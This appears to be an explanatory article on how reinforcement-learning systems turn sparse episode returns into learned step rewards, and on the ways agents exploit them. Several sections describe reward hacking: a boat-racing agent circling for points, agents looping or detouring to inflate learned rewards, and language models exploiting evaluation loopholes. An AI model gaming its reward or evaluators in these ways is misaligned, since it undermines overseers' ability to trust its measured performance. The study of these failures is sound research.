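# Learning Step Rewards from Episode Returns, and Whether Agents Can Game Them

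## Sparse rewards, learned rewards and three ways to game them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, when a game is over or new code has passed or failed its tests. Designers then often train a second reward, which scores individual steps according to how the attempts containing them turned out, and they train the agent on that. An agent can sometimes score well on this learned reward without doing the task. Because the learned reward is trained on the agent's own behaviour, the agent may also influence which steps get high scores.

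### A task that pays only on success

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the example of a corridor with five cells, called here top, upper, middle, lower and bottom. The agent starts in the middle and moves up or down. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell, and the only reward is a 1 for entering the bottom cell. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its move in each cell. A lookup table would be enough here, but in most modern systems the policy is a neural network. The episode return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which in the corridor is either 1 or 0.

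Usually the sum gives later rewards less weight. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the goal is worth 1 to an agent in the lower cell, 0.9 in the middle and 0.81 in the upper cell, so the shortest route scores best. With γ = 1 a slower route to the goal scores just as well, while with γ = 0 the agent has no reason to prefer either direction until it is right beside the goal. Factors close to 1 are common in long tasks, and with them delay lowers the return only slightly. Murphy calculates that at γ = 0.99 a goal 15 steps away is worth 0.86 and a goal 17 steps away is worth 0.84.

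The corridor has a sparse reward, one that is zero at almost every step. It is also an outcome reward, since it pays once, at the end, for success. (Usage varies. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) keeps "delayed" for rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode and "sparse" for an intermediate case.)

Sparse rewards cause two difficulties. First, the agent may never reach the goal by chance, which is unlikely in a corridor of five cells but very likely in a large maze. Second, when the agent does succeed, the return does not show which moves deserve the credit. If the agent mistakenly goes up, then goes down three times and reaches the goal, all four moves receive the same return of 1. Working out which steps caused an outcome is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and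 colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The survey illustrates it with a small task in which only the first action affects the result, although the later actions also appear in the record of every success.

With enough episodes the accidents average out, but the number needed grows with the delay. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) showed this on two simulated locomotion tasks by withholding the reward for a fixed number of steps and then giving the agent the accumulated sum. The longer the delay, the worse a standard learning algorithm performed.

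Language models that act as agents face the same problem over much longer tasks. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task, with a single verdict at the end. If the task fails, methods that spread the verdict evenly penalize one wrong tool call at turn 3 as much as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models, all published between January 2024 and July 2026, but *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still describes turning sparse outcomes into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge.

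A reward at every step would ease these difficulties. If the agent in the corridor got a reward for each cell of progress towards the bottom, it could tell a good move from a bad one immediately. But writing such a reward by hand is risky. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) points out that sparse rewards for reaching a goal are less prone to this kind of exploitation, which is much of their appeal. Learning a step reward from episode returns is an attempt to give the agent feedback at every step while keeping the outcome as the only standard.

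### The training loop

The methods differ in detail but share a cycle:

1. The agent runs episodes with its current policy, and the system stores the steps.
2. The system records the return of each episode.
3. The system refits the step reward, so that it pays more for whatever appears in good episodes and less for whatever appears in bad ones.
4. The system trains the policy on the step reward.
5. The agent runs new episodes with the changed policy, and the cycle repeats.

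Gangwani and colleagues refit the reward with about the simplest rule possible, setting the reward for an action in a state to the average return of all past episodes that contain that pair. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases the reward on a state's success rate, the share of past visits that belong to successful episodes, and adds random noise that shrinks as the number of visits grows. Memarian and colleagues train a neural network to rank episodes in the order of their true returns, and train the policy on this learned reward instead of the original one. Their system begins with 2,000 random steps, then updates the reward network after every 1,000 steps. On six simulated locomotion tasks, the system learned faster than the same algorithm with the delayed reward.

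None of these rules work if every episode returns zero, because there are no good episodes to learn from. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes this limitation for the ranking method, among others. A learned step reward can help only after the agent has had its first success, by spreading credit for that success across steps.

The literature uses several terms for this procedure. Reward shaping covers any addition to or replacement of the original reward that is meant to speed up learning. Return redistribution, or reward redistribution, means splitting an episode's return among its steps. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the popular version, in which a model learns step rewards whose sum matches the return, and these replace the reward at the end of the episode. In work on language models the usual term is process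 rewards, and a process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning or actions. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) uses "process rewards" for step rewards that a system derives from episodes and outcome labels, without anyone marking the individual steps.

The corridor is small enough to carry out the refitting by hand. Suppose the agent has recorded four episodes, without discounting. It went down twice and reached the goal. It went up twice and ended in the top cell. It went up once and down three times and reached the goal. Finally it went down once and up three times and ended at the top. Averaging the returns gives these step rewards:

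| Step | Episodes containing it | Successes among them | Step reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper cell, up | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper cell, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle cell, up | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle cell, down | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Lower cell, up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower cell, down | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After only four episodes, the learned reward in every cell is higher for moving down, the correct direction, than for moving up. The original reward distinguishes the two directions only in the lower cell. This makes the method attractive, but an agent can also exploit the same six numbers.

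### Where the gaps are

The intended goal is what the designer wants, such as a robot that reaches the end of a corridor quickly. The measured outcome is what the system records when the episode ends, such as the signal from a sensor on the last cell. In language-model training, this measurement often comes from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an outcome counts as a success. The learned step reward estimates, from a limited number of episodes, which steps are associated with good measured outcomes.

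Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the reward that training uses in its place. With a learned step reward this gap has two parts. Write G for how well an episode serves the goal, O for its measured outcome and S for the sum of its step rewards, all on one scale. Then

G − S = (G − O) + (O − S).

An agent can exploit either difference. The step reward may have errors, so that S is high when O is not. Or the outcome measure may be faulty, so that O is high when G is not, and S then inherits the fault. The equation leaves out a third way of gaming because it treats S as fixed. The system fits S to episodes that the agent produced, so the agent can steer what the reward learner learns.

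All three can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its training reward but serves the intended goal no better, or even worse. Many authors call this specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites a formal definition, which calls a reward hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, and describes hacking as a practical, everyday problem. It recommends logging the real task metrics separately, because the training reward alone still looks healthy while the agent is hacking it.

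#### Exploiting errors in the step reward

In the same table, with a limit of 20 moves per episode, the direct route to the goal earns 2/3 + 1, or about 1.7. An agent that keeps going from the middle to the upper cell and back earns 1/3 + 1 per round trip, or about 13.3 over ten round trips, without ever reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the round trips still earn more, at 5.7 against 1.6 for the direct route. The outcome measure is correct here. The error arises because the learned reward is positive for nearly every step, so a long episode can earn more than a successful one.

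Repeating the cycle counteracts this, because each wasted episode enters the record with a return of 0 and lowers the average for the steps it contains. After two wasted episodes, though, shuttling between the middle and lower cells becomes the better trick, with a total step reward of 6.7 per episode. If the agent always takes whichever of these fixed routes has the highest total, it must fail many more times before it chooses the direct route. Even then, one success can raise the step reward for moving down from the middle enough to make the shuttle to the lower cell worthwhile again. This toy example shows that a step reward can rank the moves correctly in every cell and still favour the wrong route. It uses a crude averaging rule and proves nothing about larger systems. Gangwani and colleagues got faster learning from the same rule on a 50-by-50 grid, where the environment's reward depended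 on how close to the goal the agent finished.

#### Exploiting a faulty outcome measure

The best-known example of reward hacking involves no learned reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the player raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

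In CoastRunners, the score did not match the goal, and learning a step reward would not have fixed that. In return redistribution, as *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) states, the episode's reward is the only supervision the reward model gets from the environment. If someone had hidden the points until the end of each run and trained a step reward model on the totals, a perfect model would have learned that turning in the lagoon goes with high totals, and would have rewarded it. Greater accuracy makes this worse, if anything, because the agent then gets a clear signal for the exploit at every step instead of a vague one at the end.

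Automatic checks on language models have the same weakness. They are often objective about what they test, but Wang and colleagues observe that a check of only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a guess with invented reasoning attached. A step reward learned from such a check has no other information about which of the two the designer wanted.

#### Steering what the reward learner learns

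In the corridor, an agent that shuttles until its time runs out produces evidence against shuttling. But suppose an agent counts its moves, makes nine round trips to the upper cell, and then goes down twice. It reaches the goal on the twentieth move, so the episode returns 1 and every step of the detour is recorded as part of a success. After seven such episodes, the average for going up from the middle has risen from 1/3 to 0.8, and the total reward for a round trip has risen from 1.3 to 1.8. More data has made the error worse because the agent's behaviour determined what data was collected. Discounting the recorded returns would help somewhat, but with a factor of 0.99, a success on the twentieth move still returns 0.83.

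An agent need not plan any of this. In the loop above, training optimises the current step reward and gives the agent no credit for what the next refit will do. The agent takes the detour because doing so already increases its reward, and the change in the step reward is a side effect. Theorists have also studied agents that do take future refits into account. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent has an instrumental goal, a goal it pursues for the sake of another, to tamper with the process that produces its reward. Researchers who formalise reward learning call a process riggable if the agent's actions can change its expected result. Wang and colleagues describe a related pattern in language models, where policy and evaluator adapt to each other and often end up with shared blind spots instead of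 removing them.

The three ways of gaming can occur together, but they need different remedies. More varied episodes may correct an error in the step reward but won't fix a bad sensor. A better sensor would not have stopped the detour, which really did end at the goal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about reward hacking in general, with a somewhat different list of mechanisms, and warns against pooling them into a single rate.

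### Gaming without intention

An agent can game a reward without understanding the rules or deciding to cheat, although words like "gaming" and "hacking" suggest that it does both. Training varies the agent's behaviour and makes the high-scoring variations more frequent. In CoastRunners, circling scored more than racing, so circling became more frequent as the algorithm optimised exactly the objective it had. This explanation is complete without assuming that the agent knew what a race is.

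*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them newly recounted by the researchers involved. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model would resort to manipulation and concentrates on cases that came up while people were working on something else. It separates agents that game the training signal from agents that break the constraints of their environment by doing things the developers had thought impossible. The paper's hypothetical cleaning robot games the training signal. If it is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, it may put things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. This looks like concealment to an onlooker, but it earns the reward because the clutter is no longer visible.

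Some current systems may find exploits deliberately, not only by chance. Wang and colleagues argue that large models can reason about how they will be evaluated, which would let them look for flaws in the measure. Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning itself makes exploits more frequent. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of tool use on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This compares only one pair of models under one protocol, and it doesn't show whether the tuned model was trying to cheat or had only learned habits that earned reward.

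## How algorithms turn episode returns into step rewards

In the corridor example, averaging the returns of four episodes produced six step rewards, and the agent could get more reward by shuttling back and forth than by reaching the goal. Other rules turn the same four episodes into step rewards that are much harder to exploit. The methods differ in whether the learned reward replaces the original reward or the policy still receives both, and in whether the step rewards in an episode add up to its true return exactly, approximately or not at all. If they add up exactly, an agent cannot raise its total without raising the measured outcome.

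### Paying for changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict an episode's return from the steps so far. After each step the network revises its prediction, and the step earns the change. When the episode ends, a correction pays whatever the last prediction missed. Write g(t) for the prediction after step t, with g(0) = 0, and R for the return of an episode with T steps. Then

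reward for step t = g(t) − g(t − 1)

final correction = R − g(T).

Suppose an agent looks around, walks to a table, picks up a key and unlocks a door, for a return of 1. If the predictions after the four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the step rewards are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2, and a correction of 0.1 brings the total to 1. Most of the reward goes to picking up the key. In a second episode, the agent takes the same first three steps but then drops the key down a drain, for a return of 0. If the last prediction falls to 0.2, the step rewards are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and −0.5, and a correction of −0.2 brings the total to 0. Picking up the key is still rewarded, and most of the penalty goes to dropping it.

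IRCR, the averaging rule of Gangwani and colleagues, gives each of the first three steps 0.5 because they appear in one success and one failure. Unlocking the door earns 1 and dropping the key earns 0. The successful episode totals 2.5, and the failed one still totals 1.5. Looking around earns as much as picking up the key, at least until the record includes episodes in which the agent never finds the key.

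RUDDER uses differences between successive predictions as step rewards because they make learning easier. The value of an action is the return that the agent can expect after taking it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal redistribution rewards each step with the change in this value from the previous step. The expected future reward is then zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging the immediate rewards it receives. Real predictions fall short of this ideal, but with the correction, the predictions cancel when the step rewards are added up and only R remains, so the best policies stay the same.

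The guarantee covers the undiscounted total of the rewards, but a learning algorithm may discount later rewards. Suppose an error raises the prediction by 0.7 and the prediction falls back 50 steps later. Without discounting, the two resulting rewards cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts for only 0.42, so the error gives the agent a net reward of 0.28. RUDDER's experiments all use a factor of 1, which avoids this problem, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues still warn that redistribution may introduce spurious rewards. Partly for this reason, they use an LSTM, a network with a memory. Its prediction tends to stay the same until it stores something new, while a network that predicts afresh from every state makes a slightly different error each time, and each change in the error becomes a reward.

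In one toy task used to test RUDDER, a bomb sits on a 31-by-31 grid. The agent gets small immediate rewards for moving away from the bomb, but it earns more on average by first walking up to the bomb and defusing it, which half of the time pays 1,000 at the end of the episode. RUDDER learned this faster than every rival method at every delay, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. Its results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. Added to PPO, a standard training algorithm, RUDDER sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20, and it ended with higher scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. It helped most in games where rewards come late. In Bowling, it learned to reward the actions that steered the ball.

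### Fitting step rewards that add up to the return

A more direct approach is to choose step rewards r(s, a), for action a in state s, that minimise the average over recorded episodes of

(R − sum of r(s, a) over the episode)².

In the corridor this closes both loopholes. One recorded episode went straight to the goal and another first made a round trip to the upper cell. Both returned 1, so the rewards for the two steps of the round trip must sum to 0. The same holds for a round trip to the lower cell, because one failed episode went straight to the top, another made that round trip first, and both returned 0. Many sets of rewards satisfy these conditions. The set with the smallest sum of squares assigns 1/3 to going down from the middle cell, 2/3 to going down from the lower cell, −1/3 to going up from the lower cell and 0 to the other moves. The direct route then totals 1, and round trips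 add nothing, however many the agent makes.

Larger tasks have far more steps than returns. The fit also holds only for the recorded episodes, so a network can assign quite different rewards to behaviour it has not seen. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* points out that some solutions fit the returns but give the policy little useful guidance. Adding up the rewards for every step of a long episode also takes a lot of computation, so the paper's method draws K of the T steps at random, adds up their rewards and multiplies by T/K to estimate the full sum.

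This shortcut changes what the model learns. Take a four-step episode with return 1 and step rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which add up perfectly. If K is 2, the estimate is 2 when the sample contains the third step and 0 when it doesn't, so the squared error is always 1. Rewards of 0.25 for every step give an estimate of exactly 1 each time. The loss thus includes a penalty on uneven rewards:

T² × variance of the step rewards in the episode × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

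The penalty disappears when K equals T. At K = 1, the method becomes almost the same as IRCR, with each return divided by the length of the episode. When applied to the four corridor episodes, this version assigns a reward of 0.35 to a round trip to the upper cell. Ten round trips total 3.5, compared with 0.53 for the direct route, so an agent can exploit the first loophole again.

In the experiments, however, smoothing helped. The tasks were walking and running in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the agent received its reward only at the end. With K = 64 and 30 runs per task, randomized return decomposition generally beat IRCR and RUDDER. A variant that subtracted the penalty did worse on most tasks, although the smoothed method usually did better with larger samples than with very small ones. These tasks suit the method because the return was a sum of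 hidden step rewards, mostly for steady movement. The results are weaker evidence for tasks where a few steps decide the outcome.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random point and trains a network so that the scores of the two parts add up to the return. A second network learns to estimate how much each step adds to the score of the episode so far, and the policy trains on these estimates as step rewards. The step rewards add up to the return only approximately, and only on average over episodes. Lin and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance than earlier decomposition methods. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) continues this line of work.

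### Ranking episodes and counting successes

SORS, the ranking method of Memarian and colleagues, drops the requirement that rewards add up to anything in particular. It samples pairs of recorded episodes and asks only that the one with the higher true return also gets the higher learned return. If S(A) and S(B) are the discounted sums of learned rewards in episodes A and B, the model's probability that A is the better one is

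exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct order. If the better episode scores 2 and the other scores 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. A lead of 5 raises the probability to 0.99 and brings the loss close to zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The size of the difference between the true returns doesn't affect the loss either, because the label records only which episode had the higher return.

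Memarian and colleagues considered using the learned reward only as a potential, a score for each state, with the agent rewarded according to changes in that score. This would preserve the best policies, but the effect of such rewards can fade during training, so they replaced the original reward with the learned one. Their theorem offers a different guarantee for rewards that rank all possible episodes correctly, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly meet its conditions.

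"Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments" tested SORS on six MuJoCo tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid), with five random seeds and a million steps per run. The environment accumulated the reward and delivered it every 20 steps. SORS roughly matched the same algorithm trained on the simulator's hand-designed dense reward on every task except HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer it ended with a better policy. However, a 20-step delay is mild compared with a single reward at the end of a long episode. The returns were also graded, which gives a ranking method much more information than success or failure.

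The study measured learning speed and true return, as most studies in this area do, and did not search for exploits. A high true return is good evidence that the final policy isn't failing at the task. But curves of true return alone don't show whether the learned reward rose faster than the true return, or whether the agent exploited the learned reward for a while and then recovered.

SASR, the success-rate method, keeps the original reward and adds a bonus:

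reward = original reward + λ × f(x), with x drawn from Beta(successes + 1, failures + 1).

The Beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and narrows as the counts grow. The function f rescales the result, and λ sets its weight. For a state with one recorded success and two failures, x averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten successes and twenty failures, the average is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.08. A state with no recorded successes or failures averages 0.5, so new states tend to get higher rewards than states that have mostly led to failure, which encourages exploration. In continuous environments, the same state almost never recurs exactly, so SASR estimates the counts from similar states.

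*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* compares SASR with ten other algorithms on 14 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games, over ten seeds. The tasks gave a reward of 1 for reaching the objective and almost no other reward. SASR had the highest average return on ten tasks, tied for the highest on two and came second on the other two. In a task where a four-legged robot must stand up, the bonus gradually came to increase with the height of the robot's body, which is sensible to reward in that task. SASR does not distinguish between important and unimportant states within an episode, so in the example with the key, every state on the way to the door would share the credit.

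### Tuning a bonus by its effect on the true return

All the methods so far fit a reward to past episodes in the hope that it will train a good policy. Another family adjusts the reward according to how it affects the policy. One example is LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), by Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018). *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) describes LIRPG as adding a learned bonus to the original reward and repeating two updates. Let θ be the parameters of the policy and φ the parameters of the bonus.

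1. The policy takes a small step from θ to θ′ in the direction that raises the original reward plus the bonus.
2. The system calculates how a small change in φ would have altered θ′, and changes φ in the direction that raises the *original* return of θ′.

A bonus that draws the policy into useless behaviour should therefore shrink, provided that the effect shows up in the true return soon enough.

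In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024) reach a similar end with ReLara, which trains one agent to act and another to give it a bonus. The reward agent observes the state and the chosen action, then outputs the bonus as a number. It learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to choose the bonuses that lead to the most environmental reward. The acting agent trains on the environmental reward plus β times the bonus, where β is at most 1. Ma and colleagues say they have no formal proof that the pair converges. In the SASR paper's comparison, which has the same first author, ReLara scored higher than SASR on a task of reaching a random point with a robot arm (187.9 against 170.2) but much lower on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge (2,422 against 6,738).

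To help the agent find its first reward, Devidze and colleagues add a second bonus, for exploration, in their own method, EXPLORS:

reward = original reward + learned bonus + λ/√N.

N is roughly the number of visits to similar states, so this last term shrinks as states become familiar. The learned bonus rises for actions that led to a higher true return than expected, and the update works with any training algorithm. A theorem about a simplified learner in a chain of states, with the goal at one end, shows why both bonuses matter. If the goal is 20 states away on one side and the chain extends 40 states on the other, the learner needs at least 524,288 steps on average without any bonus, and the learned bonus alone does not improve on that bound. The exploration bonus alone reduces the number to 1,240, and the two together reduce it to at most 62.

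Devidze and colleagues also placed distractions in their test environments, so theirs is one of the few studies here with something like a trap. In one task, the agent had to pick the right key out of ten and carry it to a goal. A second version also gave a reward of 0.01 for reaching the goal without the right key. Over 30 runs, adapted versions of SORS (with the original reward added) and LIRPG (with a different update) did worse than no shaping, as did EXPLORS without its exploration bonus. The full EXPLORS method did best, although in the SASR comparison it scored 0 on two of the four robot-arm tasks. Devidze and colleagues' explanation for the failures is that the small reward creates a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and that the learned bonus can push the agent further toward that policy. This resembles the feedback in the corridor, where the agent's behavior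 determined which data the reward learner received. It is not quite an exploit, because the 0.01 was real reward.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, tested misleading rewards more directly. Their method, BARFI, starts from an auxiliary reward that a designer supplies, so episode returns decide only how the system uses it. The policy trains on

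φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × auxiliary reward.

An inner loop trains the policy on this blend until it more or less settles. An outer loop then adjusts the φ terms to raise the true return of the resulting policy, favoring rewards that work even when the agent looks only a short way ahead. LIRPG estimates how the φ terms affect the policy after one update, while BARFI estimates how they affect the policy at which training settles.

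In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the best score is 500, one auxiliary reward favoured the actions of a known bad controller. Simply adding it to the task reward gave an average return of 9.0, while BARFI reached 475.5. With a helpful auxiliary reward, simple addition did slightly better than BARFI (498.9 against 487.2). In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a bonus for speed was only partly helpful. With this bonus, BARFI scored 0.90 and simple addition scored 0.63.

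In the same tests, potential-based shaping, which rewards only the change in a quantity called the potential, gave an odd result. In CartPole it scored 9.0 with the helpful advice and 500 with the bad advice. The usual guarantee did not apply, because the potential depended on actions as well as states. If every good action has the same positive potential, the discounted next potential minus the current one is slightly negative, so the agent receives a small penalty for continuing to act well.

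The clearest exploit was in a grid world, where entering the centre gave a reward of 50 and reaching the goal gave 100. An agent could keep collecting reward by circling around the centre forever, and BARFI learned to penalise entering it. Gupta and colleagues also trained a HalfCheetah robot over 15 trials with a penalty for using its motors. Most methods learned to run at the normal penalty, but only BARFI and a close variant made progress when the penalty was four times as large. These results suggest that BARFI can cope with errors in an auxiliary reward, but it does not protect against a faulty outcome measure, because the outer loop has no other way to detect a bad policy.

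### Step rewards for language-model agents

Since 2025, much of the new work has been on language models that carry out tasks over many turns. *AttnSR* (2026) lists several approaches. SPA-RL learns to estimate how much progress each step makes, and AgentPRM trains a separate model to score the promise and progress of steps. TARL uses a language model to judge each turn. FlowTracer traces how information flows through the agent's attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text.

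AttnSR also uses attention, but it needs no separate reward model. It measures how strongly each step attends to earlier steps and works backwards from the final answer, so that a step can earn credit by informing a later step that informed the answer. This gives each intermediate step k a share p(k). The step reward is

0.25 × C × (R − average recent outcome) × p(k),

where C is a confidence between 0 and 1. It is high when the final step attends strongly to the history, the shares are concentrated on a few steps, and different layers of the network agree. The original reward R stays at the end. Suppose the recent average is 0.6 and C is 0.5. In the four-step episode, success gives the first three steps 0.05 to share, for a total of 1.05. Failure gives them −0.075 to share. All steps in an episode get the same sign, so a good step in a failed episode loses reward, unlike under RUDDER.

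On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, AttnSR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on 274 new tasks from 91.2% to 97.1%. A control that simply gave later steps larger shares reached 92.3%, which suggests that the choice of steps matters, although the control also omitted the confidence term. TARL solved one task fewer than AttnSR. Gains on a set of science tasks were smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and results on a shopping benchmark were mixed. Each figure comes from a single training run.

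### What the two questions reveal

| Method | Original reward | Do the step rewards add up to the true return? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RUDDER | Replaced | Exactly, with the final correction |
| Randomized return decomposition | Replaced | Approximately |
| Diaster | Replaced | Approximately, on average |
| IRCR | Replaced | No |
| SORS | Replaced | No, only the ranking should match |
| SASR | Kept | No |
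| ReLara | Kept | No |
| LIRPG | Kept | No |
| EXPLORS | Kept | No |
| BARFI | Kept, with a learned weight | No |
| AttnSR | Kept | No, but the added total is at most 0.25 either way |

For the methods that keep the original reward, the sum in the last column includes it. Keeping it gives limited protection because a bonus can outweigh it. Suppose SASR's bonus runs from 0 to 1 and is weighted by λ = 0.6, and success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that spends 100 steps among states with a success rate of 0.5 collects about 30 in bonuses. Failed episodes will lower the success rate, as they did in the corridor, but until then the original reward has little effect.

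When outcomes are either 1 or 0, AttnSR's limit on the bonus ensures that a success totals at least 1 and a failure at most 0 before discounting, so an agent can't make a failure more rewarding than a success by wandering. The limit is looser with graded scores. If the recent average is 0.2, an episode that scores 0.50 with full confidence totals 0.575, more than one that scores 0.52 with no confidence. The confidence comes from the policy's own attention, which training changes. AttnSR prevents the policy from adjusting its attention directly to raise the bonus, but attention patterns that happen to raise it could still become more common.

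## Mathematical results on when a step reward preserves the best policy

In the best-known example of a bonus outweighing the original reward, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever the circle led towards the goal.

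Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that reward by hand, but a learned step reward can have the same fault, as in the corridor example. Several theorems give conditions under which a step reward leaves the best policy unchanged, where the best policy is the one with the highest expected return under the original reward.

### Why loops stop paying

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four states that leads to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move along the row toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that heads straight for the goal.

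The profit disappears if moving back subtracts the same bonus that moving forward added. Suppose the designer gives the four states scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in score to the reward for each move. Moving forward still gives a total reward of 2, but moving back now gives −4, so a round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer added a bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The score Φ(s) is called the potential of state s, and a move from s to s′ earns, on top of the original reward,

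γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After T steps only γ^*T* × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. That leaves −Φ(first state), which the agent's actions cannot affect, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and no policy gains by looping. Although the total cancels, single moves within a loop may still earn a positive bonus, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

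Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that this reduction is the same under any policy, so a policy that is close to the best with shaping is equally close without it.

The potential can therefore be completely wrong without changing the best policy, although a bad one can slow learning. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora (2003) that explains why for simple learners that keep a table of values. Shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the table with the potentials as first guesses, which the agent then corrects from experience. The ideal first guess is the true value of each state, because it leaves the agent almost nothing to learn.

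Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, no other bonus that depends only on a state, an action and the next state is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Bahrpeyma cautions that other bonuses can still preserve the best policy in particular environments.

Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from exploiting the added bonus, but it does not correct flaws in the original reward. In CoastRunners, the original score rewarded circling in the lagoon, so adding a potential-based bonus would have preserved the circling.

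### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode ends, the term γ^*T* × Φ(last state) remains in the return. The next move normally subtracts the potential the agent has just received, but, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the last state has no next move. Suppose the corridor's top cell has a potential of 1.5 and its bottom cell 0. Without discounting, an agent that fails at the top gets 0 + 1.5, and one that reaches the goal gets 1 + 0. Both lose the potential of the starting cell, so failing gives the higher return.

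The standard remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode and also when an episode runs out of time. A learned potential will not meet this condition by itself, so the designer has to impose it. In Klassen's row of states, the goal has a potential of 9 instead of zero. This does no harm because every episode ends there, so every policy receives the same 9.

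Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode preserves the best policy, but when the only reward is at the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potentials to try to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that the best policy is preserved.

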